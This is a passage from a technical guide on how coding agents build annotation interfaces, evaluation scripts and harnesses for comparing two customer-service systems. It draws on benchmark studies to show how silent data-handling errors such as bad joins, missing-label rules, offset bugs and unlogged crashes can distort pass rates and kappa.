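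The same fault in a list of traces would be hard to detect. An annotator would click on trace B-017, see a different trace and give it a sensible label. If the page saved that label under B-017, the label file would look normal.

Pages can also show outdated information. *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026) describes a page built by Claude Opus 4.7 that let users change a control system's setting and run a simulated test. The page scored 5 for presentation, but the test results stayed the same after three changes to the setting. On a labelling page, a similar fault might show the previous trace's actions next to the new trace's messages.

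Other display failures are easy to predict, though the evidence for them is reasoning rather than reported cases:

- A box with a fixed height cuts off a long message, and the forbidden promise was in the last sentence.
- The page collapses the system's actions into a closed section. The hamel.dev guide recommends collapsing less important details, but an annotator may never open the section.
- The page treats a customer's text as HTML. The message "Please cancel <order 5521> today" then appears as "Please cancel today", because the browser takes the part in angle brackets for a tag.
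- The page looks for a field under the wrong name and shows nothing. HumanSignal's template displays an empty string if it can't find the field. Annotators would notice an empty page, but an empty list of actions also looks normal for a system that took no action.

A polished appearance is weak evidence that an interface works. *WebRISE* (2026) tested 14 models on 442 tasks that each required a working web page. One model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored 80.8 out of 100 for visual quality on one type of instruction, but only 15.5% of its pages' responses to user actions were correct. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 65.6% of responses right with the type of instruction that suited it best. The models wrote each page in one go, and newer agents that can run and correct their code should do better.

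### What annotators should not see

If annotators know which system produced a trace, their opinion of that system can influence their labels. Hiding the `system` field isn't enough in the running example, because the identifier "B-017" also contains the system's name. An agent could easily print the identifier at the top of the page to help annotators find their place. The hamel.dev guide suggests showing the product version and evaluation scores next to each trace, which helps a developer looking for faults but would spoil a blind comparison of A and B.

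The two annotators should also not see each other's labels until they have entered their own. Otherwise, their agreement partly measures how often the second annotator accepted the first one's label, and Cohen's kappa will be too high. The FastHTML notes report Shankar's advice to hide comments if the annotations need to be independent. Sharing comments can be useful earlier, while the team is still deciding what counts as a pass. In one project described in the notes, disagreements often came from gaps in the scoring instructions.

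Later changes can undo this kind of protection. In Vir and colleagues' study, a scheduling application had a rule that each speaker could have only one slot, but all three versions lost it after a later request allowed several speakers per slot. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 61 tasks, each extending an existing software project in stages. Of the requirements that had already passed, 11.4% failed at a later check. An agent asked to "show more details about each trace" might therefore bring back a system name it had earlier hidden.

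Feng and colleagues also had an information leak in their own annotation. They used three coding agents as annotators to judge which of 147 later requests a developer could have foreseen. Each annotator was supposed to predict up to three likely next steps from the earlier requests alone, then read the actual request and label it. In the second batch of 49, an indexing error put the actual request into nine of the packets for the prediction step.

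An annotator who already knows the answer will tend to find it predictable, so this error could have made the nine requests look easier to predict than they were. Feng and colleagues corrected the program that generated the packets and checked all 49 packets. A fresh annotator then redid the nine predictions without seeing the answers. They don't say who or what wrote the program, so the error isn't evidence about how often agents make such mistakes.

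In the first batch, the earlier requests and the actual request were in the same packet, and the only safeguard was an instruction to read them in order. The third batch was safer because they were in separate packets, and the annotator's prediction was saved before the second packet became available. An interface for people can do the same by loading the hidden information only after it has saved the first answer.

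### Suggested labels

Many interfaces show annotators a label suggested by a model, usually to save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how this affects the labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. The main material was 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote, using Potato to assign themes from a list of 20.

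A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw labels from GPT-4 in one of three forms:

- a line of text below the quote that began "Suggested tags:"
- the same line with a note that the tags came from AI
- highlighting on the suggested options in the form itself

The suggestions changed the labels a great deal. The table also includes F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of the model's labels that appear in the human labels with the share of the human labels that the model found.

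| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five annotators also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five annotators also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1, judged by the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1's average F1, judged by the human labels | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The F1 figures with suggestions come from the groups that saw plain text. In the Llama row, the annotators had seen Llama's suggestions. Each model therefore appeared much better when its own suggestions had influenced the people who judged it. Telling annotators that the tags came from AI did not prevent this, and unanimous agreement was most common with the highlighted options. The suggestions also changed what the labels implied about the conversations. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotes to 19.

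Annotators took 66 to 79 seconds per quote with suggestions from GPT-4 and 54 seconds without them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident with the suggestions.

The experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse, because many quotes had several defensible labels and there was no independent correct answer. Schroeder and colleagues also note that experts might resist suggestions better than the online workers in the study. The effect may be smaller for a question with a clearer answer, such as whether a customer received a refund. But even good suggestions make the labels unsuitable for checking the model that suggested them, so the company can only use the labels to test an automatic scorer if the interface hid the scorer's verdicts from the annotators.

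### Buttons, keys and default choices

The annotator now has to enter a label. If "pass" is already selected when the page opens, an annotator who goes straight to the next trace may save a pass without deciding on one. In the label file, that default is indistinguishable from a judgement. Ten such labels on traces that should have failed would add five percentage points to a system's pass rate, which is more than A's lead over B.

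A checkbox has a similar problem because an empty box can mean "no" or "not answered". The interface should start without a selection, prevent annotators from saving an empty answer, and offer a separate option for cases they can't decide. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators, for instance, could choose "none" if no theme applied.

Keyboard shortcuts create other risks. Abdallah's page moves to the next item as soon as the reviewer submits a score, and both Abdallah and the hamel.dev guide recommend working from the keyboard. If an annotator holds a key down slightly too long, the browser can report it several times, and unless the program ignores the repeats, it will label the next trace before the annotator has read it. If shortcuts stay active in the comment box, typing the letter "p" there might record a pass. These input failures are all inferred from how browsers and forms behave, rather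 than taken from reported cases in agent-built interfaces.

### Marking a passage

When an annotator marks a passage in a failed trace, the interface usually saves it as two offsets, the positions where the passage starts and ends. The same passage can have different offsets in different programming languages.

Take the message "👍 Refund issued". JavaScript, which runs in the browser, counts text in 16-bit units. The thumbs-up needs two of these units and the space needs one, so "Refund" starts at position 3 and ends just before position 9. Python counts the emoji as one character. If the evaluation script is written in Python and uses the saved offsets directly, it cuts out the wrong text:

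```python
text = "👍 Refund issued"

text[3:9]   # "efund "
text[2:8]   # "Refund"
```

The code raises no exception because 3 and 9 are valid positions in both languages. Each emoji of this kind before the passage shifts the result by one more character, while passages before the first emoji are unaffected. A developer who tests the tool on plain English text will therefore see correct results.

The script can convert the offsets by treating the text as 16-bit units, each of which takes up two bytes:

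```python
units = text.encode("utf-16-le")
units[2*3:2*9].decode("utf-16-le")   # "Refund"
```

It is also worth saving the selected words along with the offsets. The script can then compare the two and stop if they differ.

Offsets can also be wrong in text without emoji. A browser measures a selection from the start of the piece of text that contains it. If the page shows each message separately, "Refund" may have the same offsets in the first and the ninth message, so the interface must also save which message the annotator marked. Removing line breaks or extra spaces for display also shifts the offsets. It is unknown how often coding agents overlook the difference in how JavaScript and Python count emoji.

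### Saving the label

Vir and colleagues' image gallery is the closest documented example of a label attached to the wrong record. Users could mark pictures as favourites, and all three versions stored each favourite by the picture's position in the list instead of its identity. After a reload, the saved favourites referred to different pictures.

An annotation interface that stored labels by row number would have the same fault. If someone later removed B's 20 crashed runs from the list, every label after the first removed row would be attached to the wrong trace. Reshuffling the traces would be worse, because it would mismatch almost every label. Vir and colleagues also found that a scheduler built by Lovable lost all its data on reload, which is easier to notice.

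Timing can cause a related failure, although this is inferred rather than documented. Suppose the page displays B-017 as soon as the annotator labels B-016, but keeps saving labels under B-016 until the server confirms the first one. If the annotator labels B-017 before then, the new label overwrites the one for B-016, and B-017 gets none. A developer who clicks slowly through a few test records will not see this. The program can prevent it by recording the displayed record's identifier with the label at the moment of the click.

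Recent benchmarks measure how often a page looks right but fails to save the correct data. In *LiveUIBench* (2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested 17 models on 500 tasks with applications such as to-do lists and shared expenses. The model built each application and then operated it, calling a simulated service to carry out the user's requests. The researchers checked what the screen showed separately from what happened in the service.

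Of the episodes (single steps in a task) with both kinds of check, 4,254 passed the screen check, but 1,351 of these (32%) failed the service checks. More often, in 2,305 episodes, the service checks passed but the screen didn't show the required result. On a labelling page, this could make annotators think a label was lost and enter it again.

The best model, Grok 4.6, produced applications that opened correctly on 491 of the 500 tasks, but it passed every check on only 19.6% of the tasks. These rates probably understate how reliable an annotation interface would be, because its finished code would handle each click the same way, whereas the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had to interpret every request and could make a new mistake each time.

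In one of their examples, a user asked to change a task's priority to medium, and the page confirmed the change. The saved record had low priority, even after the page was refreshed and reopened. Reloading a page can therefore reveal that a label is missing, but it may not reveal that the saved label is wrong, so someone has to read the stored record. The benchmark in *FullStack-Agent* (2026) counts an action on the page as successful only if the corresponding database entries are correct.

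These benchmarks do not show what happens when two annotators work at the same time. *WebRISE* excludes databases and multiple users, and the tasks in *LiveUIBench* follow a sequence of requests. If the program stores one label per trace, the second annotator's label replaces the first, and the company can no longer calculate their agreement. If each annotator's program loads the whole label file, adds a label and writes the file back, the later write deletes any labels the other annotator saved in the meantime.

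The fix is to store every submission as a new row with the trace's identifier, the annotator's name and the time. Zhang and colleagues used a similar design for reviews of their benchmark tasks. They recorded each review's reviewer, judgement, comment and time, and kept changed decisions traceable to the earlier ones.

### Exporting the labels

An interface can save every label correctly and still export a misleading file. For example, it might number the two buttons in the order they appear, so that "pass" is stored as 0 and "fail" as 1. A person or agent who sees only the exported file would probably read 1 as a pass. They would then count A's 118 passes as 82, which is still a believable result. Exporting the words "pass" and "fail" removes the ambiguity.

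Under the company's procedure, a trace on which the annotators disagreed has two individual labels and one agreed label. If the export contains only the agreed labels, nobody can calculate kappa from it. If it contains all three without marking which is which, the evaluation script may count the same trace more than once when it matches labels to traces.

Exports can also omit the reason a label is missing. A file that lists only saved labels looks the same whether an annotator skipped a trace, the page failed to save the label, or the run crashed and never entered the queue. These export failures are again predictions, not documented cases. If the export had a row for every trace and a column giving the reason for any missing label, the company could tell B's 20 crashes apart from labels that the interface lost.

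## Building the evaluation script

With the labels exported, the company asks its coding agent for a script that reports each system's pass rate. The company doesn't specify how to handle a crash, a trace with two labels, or a label that is missing for some other reason, so the agent has to choose a rule for each case. No study has counted how often agents choose a bad rule when they write evaluation scripts. The evidence here comes from studies of agents that analyse or prepare data, which involves the same loading, joining and averaging of tables.

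Agents seldom mention that they have made a choice. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) made the target unclear in 51 prediction tasks. In one task, they renamed the target column from `count` to `val_1`, added a similar column called `val_2`, and asked the agent to "predict value". Agents running on five different models chose the wrong column in 39 to 63% of the tasks. Guessing between two columns would give about the same result, so the more important finding is that no agent pointed out the ambiguity.

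When the agents could ask one question before starting, they recovered much of the lost performance. But prompts that encouraged questions made them ask about tasks that were already clear, and more restrictive prompts made them go back to guessing. Writing the rules into the request is therefore safer than relying on the agent to ask about them.

### Parsing the records

Each line of the trace file contains a list of messages of varying length. Most analysis code works on flat tables, so the agent has to decide what one row represents. Calculating a pass rate requires one row per trace. One row per message is useful for searching the text, but if the script attaches the labels and averages over all rows, a trace with 30 messages counts 30 times as much as a trace with one. If long conversations fail more often, both systems will look worse than they are.

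The agent also decides how the script handles a line it can't read. If the harness crashed while writing a trace, the file may contain half a line. Code that catches the exception and continues will drop that run, and the pass rate will cover 199 traces instead of 200. Letting the exception stop the script is less convenient, but it leads somebody to look at the line.

Unusual file formats often cause visible errors. In *AgenticDataBench* (2026), agents failed to repair their own errors most often on healthcare tasks, because formats such as ARFF, a text format for data tables, frequently caused parsing errors. A familiar function can do more damage because its errors can go unnoticed. In a case study in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), three files of hourly geomagnetic measurements had no header row, so the usual loading function in pandas, a Python library for tables,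 treated the first row of measurements as column names. The script then joined the files and produced 260 times too many rows without raising an exception. A rule that flags any step multiplying the number of rows by more than five caught the error on a 100-row sample, and the agent's next attempt was correct.

### Converting types

A task number can be stored as the number 17 in one file and as the text "17" in another. If the agent joins the files on this column with pandas, it gets an exception. If it looks the labels up in a Python dictionary, 17 and "17" are different keys, so the lookup returns nothing, without a warning, and the trace appears to have no label.

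Labels cause similar trouble. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so `bool("fail")` is `True`, and a script that converts labels this way counts every labelled trace as a pass. Someone would probably notice a 100% pass rate, but a conversion error that affects only some rows is harder to spot.

In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on data with many such inconsistencies. They interviewed six companies that build data agents and corrupted public datasets to resemble the companies' data. In one column, amounts appeared as `1500000`, `$1,500,000`, `1.5M` and words. A book had the identifier `bid_123` in one table and `bref_123` in another.

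The best of three agents was correct in 57% of its attempts at the 104 questions. About 90% of the wrong answers came from a bad plan or faulty code, and few came from choosing the wrong data. To extract values from free text, the agents relied almost entirely on search patterns, which miss any variant the agent didn't anticipate. One harness wrote all of the company's traces, so its data should be much cleaner, and 57% is probably too low an estimate for its script.

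### Joining labels to traces

The agent must now choose a join type. An inner join keeps only the traces that have a label, so B's 20 crashed runs disappear and its pass rate becomes 62.2%. A left join keeps all 200 traces but leaves 20 labels empty, which later code has to handle. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which re-examined agents' failures on a benchmark of data pipelines, lists inner joins that exclude valid rows among the agents' typical errors. It attributes some other failures to duplicate rows in the benchmark's expected answers.

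Joining tables on identifiers that don't match produces no warning either. In an example from *Beyond Reproducible Research* (2026), two tables with badly formatted data should combine into three complete rows. A left join returns three rows with an empty column, and an inner join returns no rows. Anyone who looks at the output will notice a complete mismatch, but a partial one is less obvious. If the label file dropped leading zeros and used "B-17" for trace B-017, the first 99 traces of each system would lose their labels and the other 101 would keep them.

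Joining on the wrong column can also give a believable result. Both systems attempted the same tasks, so each `task_id` belongs to one trace from A and one from B. If the script matches labels to traces by `task_id` alone, every trace gets both systems' labels. Each system then has 380 rows with 230 passes, so the script reports 60.5% for both, and the company would conclude that they are equally good.

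Repeated labels distort the result even if the script uses the right column. They are normal in a label file that stores every submission as a new row, as the fix for overwritten labels requires. Suppose annotators saved 30 of A's traces twice with the same label, and 27 of those traces passed. A join creates one row for every match, so each of the 30 traces now counts twice:

| | Rows for A | Passes | Pass rate |
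|---|---|---|---|
| One label per trace | 200 | 118 | 59.0% |
| 30 traces with two labels | 230 | 145 | 63.0% |

A's pass rate rises by four points because the repeated traces passed more often (90%) than the rest. If they had passed 59% of the time, the rate would have stayed about the same, but the row count would still have been wrong. The five-fold growth rule that caught the geomagnetic error would miss this one, because the table grew by only 15%. pandas can check for repeats during the join:

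```python
merged = traces.merge(labels, on="trace_id",
                      how="left", validate="one_to_one")
```

The last argument makes pandas raise an exception if an identifier appears twice in either table. The agent then needs a rule for choosing between labels. Keeping only the first row is common, but it discards corrections if the annotator changed a label. Keeping the latest row works for one annotator's corrections but not for disagreements between two annotators, which the company settles through discussion.

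Agents rarely report contradictions like this. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions about tables after removing or contradicting the data needed to answer them. A response scored 1 if the model declined to answer or asked for clarification and gave the right reason, 0.5 if it noticed the problem but answered anyway, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 16.49% for missing data but only 0.46% for contradictions, such as two values for the same fact or the same header on two different columns. Scores rose but stayed low when the prompt told models about such problems. If trace B-031 has one "pass" and one "fail", an agent will probably use one and not mention the other.

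Shi, Liu and colleagues also tested whether models could still answer correctly after harmless changes to a table. Adding rows explicitly marked as not being observations reduced accuracy the most for all eight models. A trace file can easily contain such rows, for example from a developer's test runs of the harness.

### Missing labels

Even after a correct left join, two very similar lines of code can reverse the comparison between A and B. Here `b` is the table of B's 200 runs:

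```python
(b["label"] == "pass").mean()                  # 0.560
b["label"].map({"pass": 1, "fail": 0}).mean()  # 0.622
```

The first line compares each label with "pass". An empty label doesn't match, so the crashed runs count as failures. The second line turns the labels into numbers but leaves the empty ones empty, and pandas skips empty values when it calculates a mean. The average function in SQL, the standard language for database queries, skips them too. An agent could write either line without having thought about crashes. If the column uses pandas' nullable text type, an empty label stays empty in the comparison, so both lines give 0.622.

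Some files use a number for a missing value, often a negative one, which creates more ways to go wrong:

| Treatment of B's 20 crashed runs | B's pass rate | System in the lead (A has 59.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 112/200 = 56.0% | A |
| Leave them out | 112/180 = 62.2% | B |
| Average a missing-value code of −1 with the other scores | 92/200 = 46.0% | A |
| Mistake the code for a pass | 132/200 = 66.0% | B |

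The last two rows are errors. The first two measure different things, and calculating the share of all 200 tasks requires counting crashes as failures. Stoisser and colleagues likewise score invalid and timed-out runs as 0 in their benchmark and keep them in the total.

If the company's own test server caused the crashes, the best solution is to rerun the 20 crashed tasks. B would overtake A if it passed at least seven of them. If a rerun isn't possible, the company should compare the systems only on the 180 tasks that both finished. B's 62.2% and A's 59.0% aren't comparable, because A's figure includes the 20 tasks that B's leaves out. On the 180 shared tasks, A would lead by 113 to 112 if it had passed five of the other 20, but B would lead by 112 to 106 if A had passed twelve of them.

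Whichever rule the company chooses, the script should apply it to runs with the status "crashed", not to every run without a label. Otherwise, the script also counts a run as a system failure when the interface lost its label.

### Miscoded values in survey data

Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic coding without the cloud* how mistakes with missing values can affect a conclusion. They had eight open-weight models, small enough to run on consumer hardware, prepare data from Next Steps, a study that has followed young people in England from the age of 14. Each model wrote R code, similar in kind to an evaluation script, for 20 tasks and produced up to 102 variables, such as sex, income and education. Nixon and colleagues compared the results cell by cell with a dataset that experienced researchers had prepared.

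Of the eight models, one produced no usable output. The other seven created at least 95% of the requested variables, but only 55 to 86% of those were correct. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, got 86.2% right. This rose to 94.4% when Nixon and colleagues left missing values out of the comparison, so more than half of its incorrect variables were due to how it coded missing values.

Gemma's share of correct variables fell from 86.2% with detailed instructions to 63.1% with a shorter prompt that named only the variables and their categories.

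These figures come from a fairly lenient test, which counted a categorical variable as correct if 95% of its cells matched. A column of 200 pass/fail labels could contain ten mistakes and still count as correct, and those mistakes would be enough to put B ahead of A if they all favoured B.

Nixon and colleagues then ran six simple regressions on the data from the best and worst of the seven models. Each regression estimates the average difference in body mass index (BMI) or income between two groups:

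| Outcome and groups compared | Researchers' data | Gemma 4 31B | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI, White and Black African | −1.29 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| BMI, in paid work at 19 and other | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BMI, male and female | −0.68 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Income (£), White and Black African | 54.2 | 54.2 | 165 |
| Income (£), in paid work at 19 and other | −38.6 | −38.6 | 10.6 |
| Income (£), male and female | 46.1 | 46.1 | 38.0 |

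Gemma's data gave the same results as the researchers' data in all six regressions. Ministral's data gave nearly the same BMI results, but all three income results differed. Its script had coded a group of missing incomes as 1 instead of −1, so they were treated as real incomes. The script ran without warnings, and the variables looked normal.

The mistake was large enough to change a researcher's conclusions. In the correct data, the 95% confidence interval for paid work runs from −64.2 to −12.2, entirely below zero. In Ministral's data it runs from −14.8 to 36.0, so the difference could be zero. For ethnicity, the mistake made an uncertain difference look clear.

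Ministral also handled missing values wrongly when it derived the sex variable, but it rarely confused men and women, so the BMI difference changed by only 0.02. The number of wrong cells is therefore a poor guide to the error in the result, because that error depends on which cells are wrong and whether the analysis uses them. Six regressions with two models are too few to estimate how often this kind of error changes a finding.

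### Scoring and averaging

In the running example, the annotators have already scored the traces, so the script only has to read "pass" or "fail". If the company replaces them with a model judge, the script has to find the verdict in the judge's reply. A simple test for the word "pass" would count "This does not pass" as a pass. The agent also has to decide whether the script records a reply with no verdict as a failure or as a missing score. Recording a failure hides the missing verdict, just as it hides the fact that a scorer never ran.

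As a deliberate compromise, Ma and colleagues' own scoring code accepts any response that contains the complete correct answer, even if the response also contains wrong information, because finding the extra errors would require a person or a language model. This is reasonable for a benchmark of data questions, but in customer service the same rule would pass a reply that gives the customer both the right refund amount and a wrong one.

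The agent must then decide how to average the scores. Suppose 150 of the company's tasks are delivery changes and 50 are refunds, with crashes counted as failures:

| System | Delivery changes | Refunds | All 200 tasks | Mean of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 (65.3%) | 20 (40.0%) | 59.0% | 52.7% |
| B | 82 (54.7%) | 30 (60.0%) | 56.0% | 57.3% |

A leads if every task counts equally, and B leads if both types of request count equally. The overall rate is the better choice if the tasks reflect what customers ask for. The mean of the two rates makes sense if the company chose the numbers of tasks arbitrarily and considers both types equally important. Published benchmarks use both methods. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis sessions, averages scores within each session and then across sessions, so a long session doesn't count more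 than a short one.

Grouping a table by request type can also remove data, because pandas leaves out rows with no type unless the agent changes the default setting. It's worth checking that the trace counts in the grouped table still add up to 200 for each system.

### Agreement between annotators

The script may also have to calculate Cohen's kappa (κ) from the observed agreement p_o and the chance agreement p_e. Xu and colleagues provide a full example. Three people checked 450 verdicts from the model that judged their benchmark's answers, one person per verdict:

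| | Person: wrong | Person: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge: wrong | 212 | 9 | 221 |
| Model judge: correct | 22 | 207 | 229 |
| Total | 234 | 216 | 450 |

They agreed on 212 + 207 = 419 answers, so p_o is 419/450, or 0.931. The chance of both saying "wrong" is (221/450) × (234/450), and the chance of both saying "correct" is (229/450) × (216/450). These add up to a p_e of 0.500. Kappa is therefore (0.931 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500), or 0.86. The table also shows that the judge was more often too lenient (22 answers) than too strict (9), which can't be seen from kappa alone.

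The row totals don't match the description of the sample, in which the judge had marked 225 answers correct and 225 wrong. The difference barely affects kappa here, but a script could catch it by comparing the totals with the planned numbers.

To calculate kappa, the script has to pair the two annotators' labels for each trace. If the agent pairs them by row number and one file is in a different order, it compares labels for different traces. These pairs agree only about as often as chance predicts. If a share m of the pairs is wrong in this way and each annotator's overall pass rate stays the same, the new kappa is approximately:

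κ_new = (1 − m) × κ

The two annotators in the earlier example had a kappa of 0.79. If one of their files is missing a row halfway through, a script that pairs labels by row order will mismatch every label after that point. With half of the pairs wrong, kappa drops to about 0.40. The company might then retrain its annotators or rewrite the labelling instructions, even though the fault is in the script. Matching labels by trace identifier prevents the mismatch.

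Missing labels can inflate kappa. If the script fills the empty labels of the 20 crashed runs with "none" for both annotators, it counts 20 agreements on runs the annotators never looked at. Over all 400 traces, kappa then rises from 0.79 to 0.82.

### How often wrong results look normal

*Fail Loudly*, published in September 2026, gives the best count of silent errors. The agent it audited, DS-STAR, attempted 1,054 tasks from three data-analysis benchmarks and failed 580 of them. In 405 of those failures, about 38% of all runs, the error was silent. None of the tasks involved writing an evaluation tool.

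The audit sorts silent errors into five categories. In an evaluation script, they might look like this:

- **Wrong scope or selection:** the script reads only some of the traces or includes trial runs.
- **Wrong transformation:** a join repeats traces that have two labels.
- **Wrong calculation:** the script divides passes by the wrong total.
- **Wrong output:** the script reports the number of failures under the heading "passes".
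- **Fabricated or unsupported data:** the agent fills in labels that nobody entered.

*Fail Loudly* also presents a system called RADAR that tries to turn silent errors into visible ones. The agent has to submit each operation in a structured form that names its input tables. RADAR records what it observes about those tables and compares each new operation with the records. Its main checks are:

- It rejects a filter for a value that isn't in the column, provided that it has seen a complete list of the column's values. It would reject `status = 'failed'` if the only values were "finished" and "crashed".
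- It rejects column names that don't exist in any of the inputs.
- It asks for a matching condition if a query combines two tables without one. In one task, DS-STAR or a similar agent without this check combined two top-five rankings into a table of 25 rows.
- It returns information about the values and join keys if a filter or join produces no rows.
- It checks that the final answer has the right type and includes any required files.

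With the same underlying model, RADAR reduced silent errors on the 1,054 tasks from 405 to 289 and runs that delivered nothing from 84 to 24. Part of the improvement came from a better search for relevant data at the start. When the researchers switched off only the checks and the feedback and repairs that depend on them, there were 377 silent errors, so these parts prevented about a quarter of those errors.

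The benefit varied by type of error. Among runs that delivered a result, transformation errors fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but scope and selection errors only fell from 17.6% to 15.6%. This is a weakness for evaluation scripts because leaving out crashed runs is a scope error. RADAR's check on joins also wouldn't catch the 30 repeated labels, since that join does have a matching condition. A program can check whether a column exists without a definition of what the company wants to measure, but it can't determine whether a crash should count as a failure unless someone has written down the rule.

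### Changing the script later

Evaluators usually ask for more than one number. The company might ask for the pass rates, then ask what they would be without the crashed runs, and then request a table by type of request. That table should count crashes as failures again, because the company asked about excluding them only as a hypothetical.

Xu and colleagues tested this kind of sequence. They built 68 sessions from public data-analysis notebooks, with an average of 33 requests each, and kept the agent's variables in memory throughout. The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48% of the requests correctly. Averaged over the five models, accuracy depended strongly on the type of request:

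| Type of request | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Set up a new definition or result | 44.4% |
| Change a rule from now on | 32.2% |
| Try a different rule for one answer | 28.5% |
| Return to an earlier version | 22.2% |

Accuracy also fell by almost 47 points between the first and last tenth of a session. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because later requests build on earlier answers that may already be wrong. Depending on the model, 52 to 69% of the errors involved the session's history, such as using an outdated rule or continuing from a wrong intermediate result. A coding agent classified the errors. People who classified 200 of them without seeing its labels agreed with it 81.5% of the time (kappa = 0.75).

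In a test with GPT-5.4, clearing the agent's variables partway through a session helped slightly when the session was going badly but did considerable harm when it was going well, because the agent had to reconstruct its earlier work from the conversation. An evaluator can avoid this trade-off by having the agent keep all the steps in one saved script, with a named setting at the top for how to treat crashes. The agent then produces each new table by rerunning the script on the original files, and it can answer a hypothetical question by changing the setting for that run only.

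## Running the evaluation and storing its results

Rerunning a script on the original files gives the right answer only if those files record what happened. The harness writes those files and controls when each run ends, whether the scorer starts, what is stored after a crash or an empty response, and which version of the scoring code is used. The evidence on how harnesses handle these steps comes mostly from published evaluation tools whose authorship is unknown. One study concerns code that a language model wrote, but that code was the system under test, not the harness.

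### When a run is over

A run can end because the system stops by itself, time runs out, or something breaks. Harnesses differ widely in how they treat timeouts and crashes.

A harness that stores every timeout as a failure would get some results wrong, because runs that time out can still contain useful work or even pass. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark with a limit of five hours per run, scores whatever files the agent has produced when time runs out. Runs that timed out averaged 20.7 points out of 100, compared with 33.2 for runs that ended earlier, which suggests that many of them contained useful work. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which analyses runs on Terminal-Bench, 11.8% of the timed-out runs that the scorer checked had passed. Storing every timeout as a failure would also treat systems unequally, because some reach the limit far more often. In *Agents' Last Exam*,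 5.7% of runs in OpenClaw timed out, compared with 0.3% in OpenHands.

To handle crashes, *TerminalWorld* (2026) separates failures by the agent from errors that stopped the agent from starting, and reports the pass rate with and without those errors. *EverydayBench* (2026) instead discards any attempt interrupted by a timeout or execution failure and repeats the task until an attempt finishes without one. If B caused its own 20 crashes, repeating those tasks until they finish would hide a one-in-ten crash rate that the company's customers would notice.

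It is safer to store a crash and decide later how to count it. *SpatialBench* (2025) records a crashed run as `passed: false` and `missing: true`. This counts the run as a failure, but the `missing` field lets anyone who prefers another rule recalculate the result. *SpatialBench* also adds a failure for every run that is absent from the results but present in a complete reference run. This keeps the totals equal, but it could count a lost file as a failure of the tested system.

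How an evaluation scores crashed trials matters little if crashes are rare. *SkillsBench* (2026) counts trials without a scored result as zero, but this affected only 78 of its 9,396 trials, and the paper lists their causes. In the data behind *Benchmarks as Software*, infrastructure failures made up about 27% of the trials. At that rate, the scoring rule could easily determine which system ranks first.

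Readers usually can't tell which rule a tool has applied. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, audited the code of 50 repositories that calculate benchmark or training scores. None of them reports the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the main score. Similar events also lead to different results:

| Tool | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | The test container fails | Counts as a failed task |
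| SWE-bench | The agent submits an empty patch (a file of code changes) | Drops out of the total |
| WebArena | A run raises an exception | Drops out of the average |
| aider's benchmark | A run raises an exception | Counts as a failed task |
| MT-Bench | The judge model's reply has no readable score | Gets a score of −1, which a later step removes |
| promptfoo | The judge model's reply has no readable score | Gets a score of 0 |

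Inspect does better than most because it reports errors for individual samples by default. Users can also let it continue after an error, but it then doesn't count failures by type. A coding agent told to make sure a long evaluation finishes could easily choose that setting.

### Empty responses that pass for finished work

Some failed runs look like completed ones. In *Mingbird* (2026), an agent called agent-mini lost its connection to the model server in eight runs, and its runner recorded all eight as completed. Anyone looking only at the scores would have blamed the model for tasks it never had a chance to attempt.

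Wang and Sengupta (*From Translation to Superset*, 2026) found a similar fault after using a language model to translate Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, from Rust into Python. They ran both versions on the same benchmark tasks with GPT-5.4. When their account reached its usage limit, the connection to the model began returning empty responses without an error. The agent treated an empty response as the end of the task and marked the task complete without doing any work. A scorer would correctly fail the untouched project, and the result would look like an ordinary failure by the model.

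Both versions had this flaw, but it affected only the Python run because the Rust run used a fresh API key. Anyone comparing the two runs at that point would have wrongly attributed the effects of a usage limit to the translation. The Python version had passed all 2,621 of its unit tests despite the flaw. Once Wang and Sengupta made the program detect empty responses and retry over another connection, it produced a patch for every task, so counting missing patches would have revealed the problem.

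Wang and Sengupta installed the Python version in the same Python environment as the packages that the tasks needed, which broke some of the tasks and also distorted that version's results. The Rust version didn't interfere with the tasks. After they separated the environments and installed a missing search tool, the Python version's score on Terminal-Bench rose from 35% to 45%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because a score of 45% on 80 tasks has a standard error of about 5.6 points, and a full rerun after one more fix scored 42.5%. In the end, the two versions performed about equally well. The Python version solved 59 of 80 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the Rust version solved 56.

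*When Agents Fail* (2026) checks separately whether a run ended normally and whether the scorer received something it could score. Both results are worth storing, but a run can pass both checks even if the model never gave a non-empty reply. On Terminal-Bench, for example, a run counts as valid if it returns without a timeout or software failure and the tests then produce a usable result. A harness should therefore also store the number of non-empty replies.

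### A scorer that ran on half of the runs

Liu provides the most detailed evidence of harness errors in published results, having recomputed parts of two public leaderboards from their stored files without running any agents. The first, HAL, is described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026). Its developers built a shared harness to eliminate common bugs and tested it with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. The second is for τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

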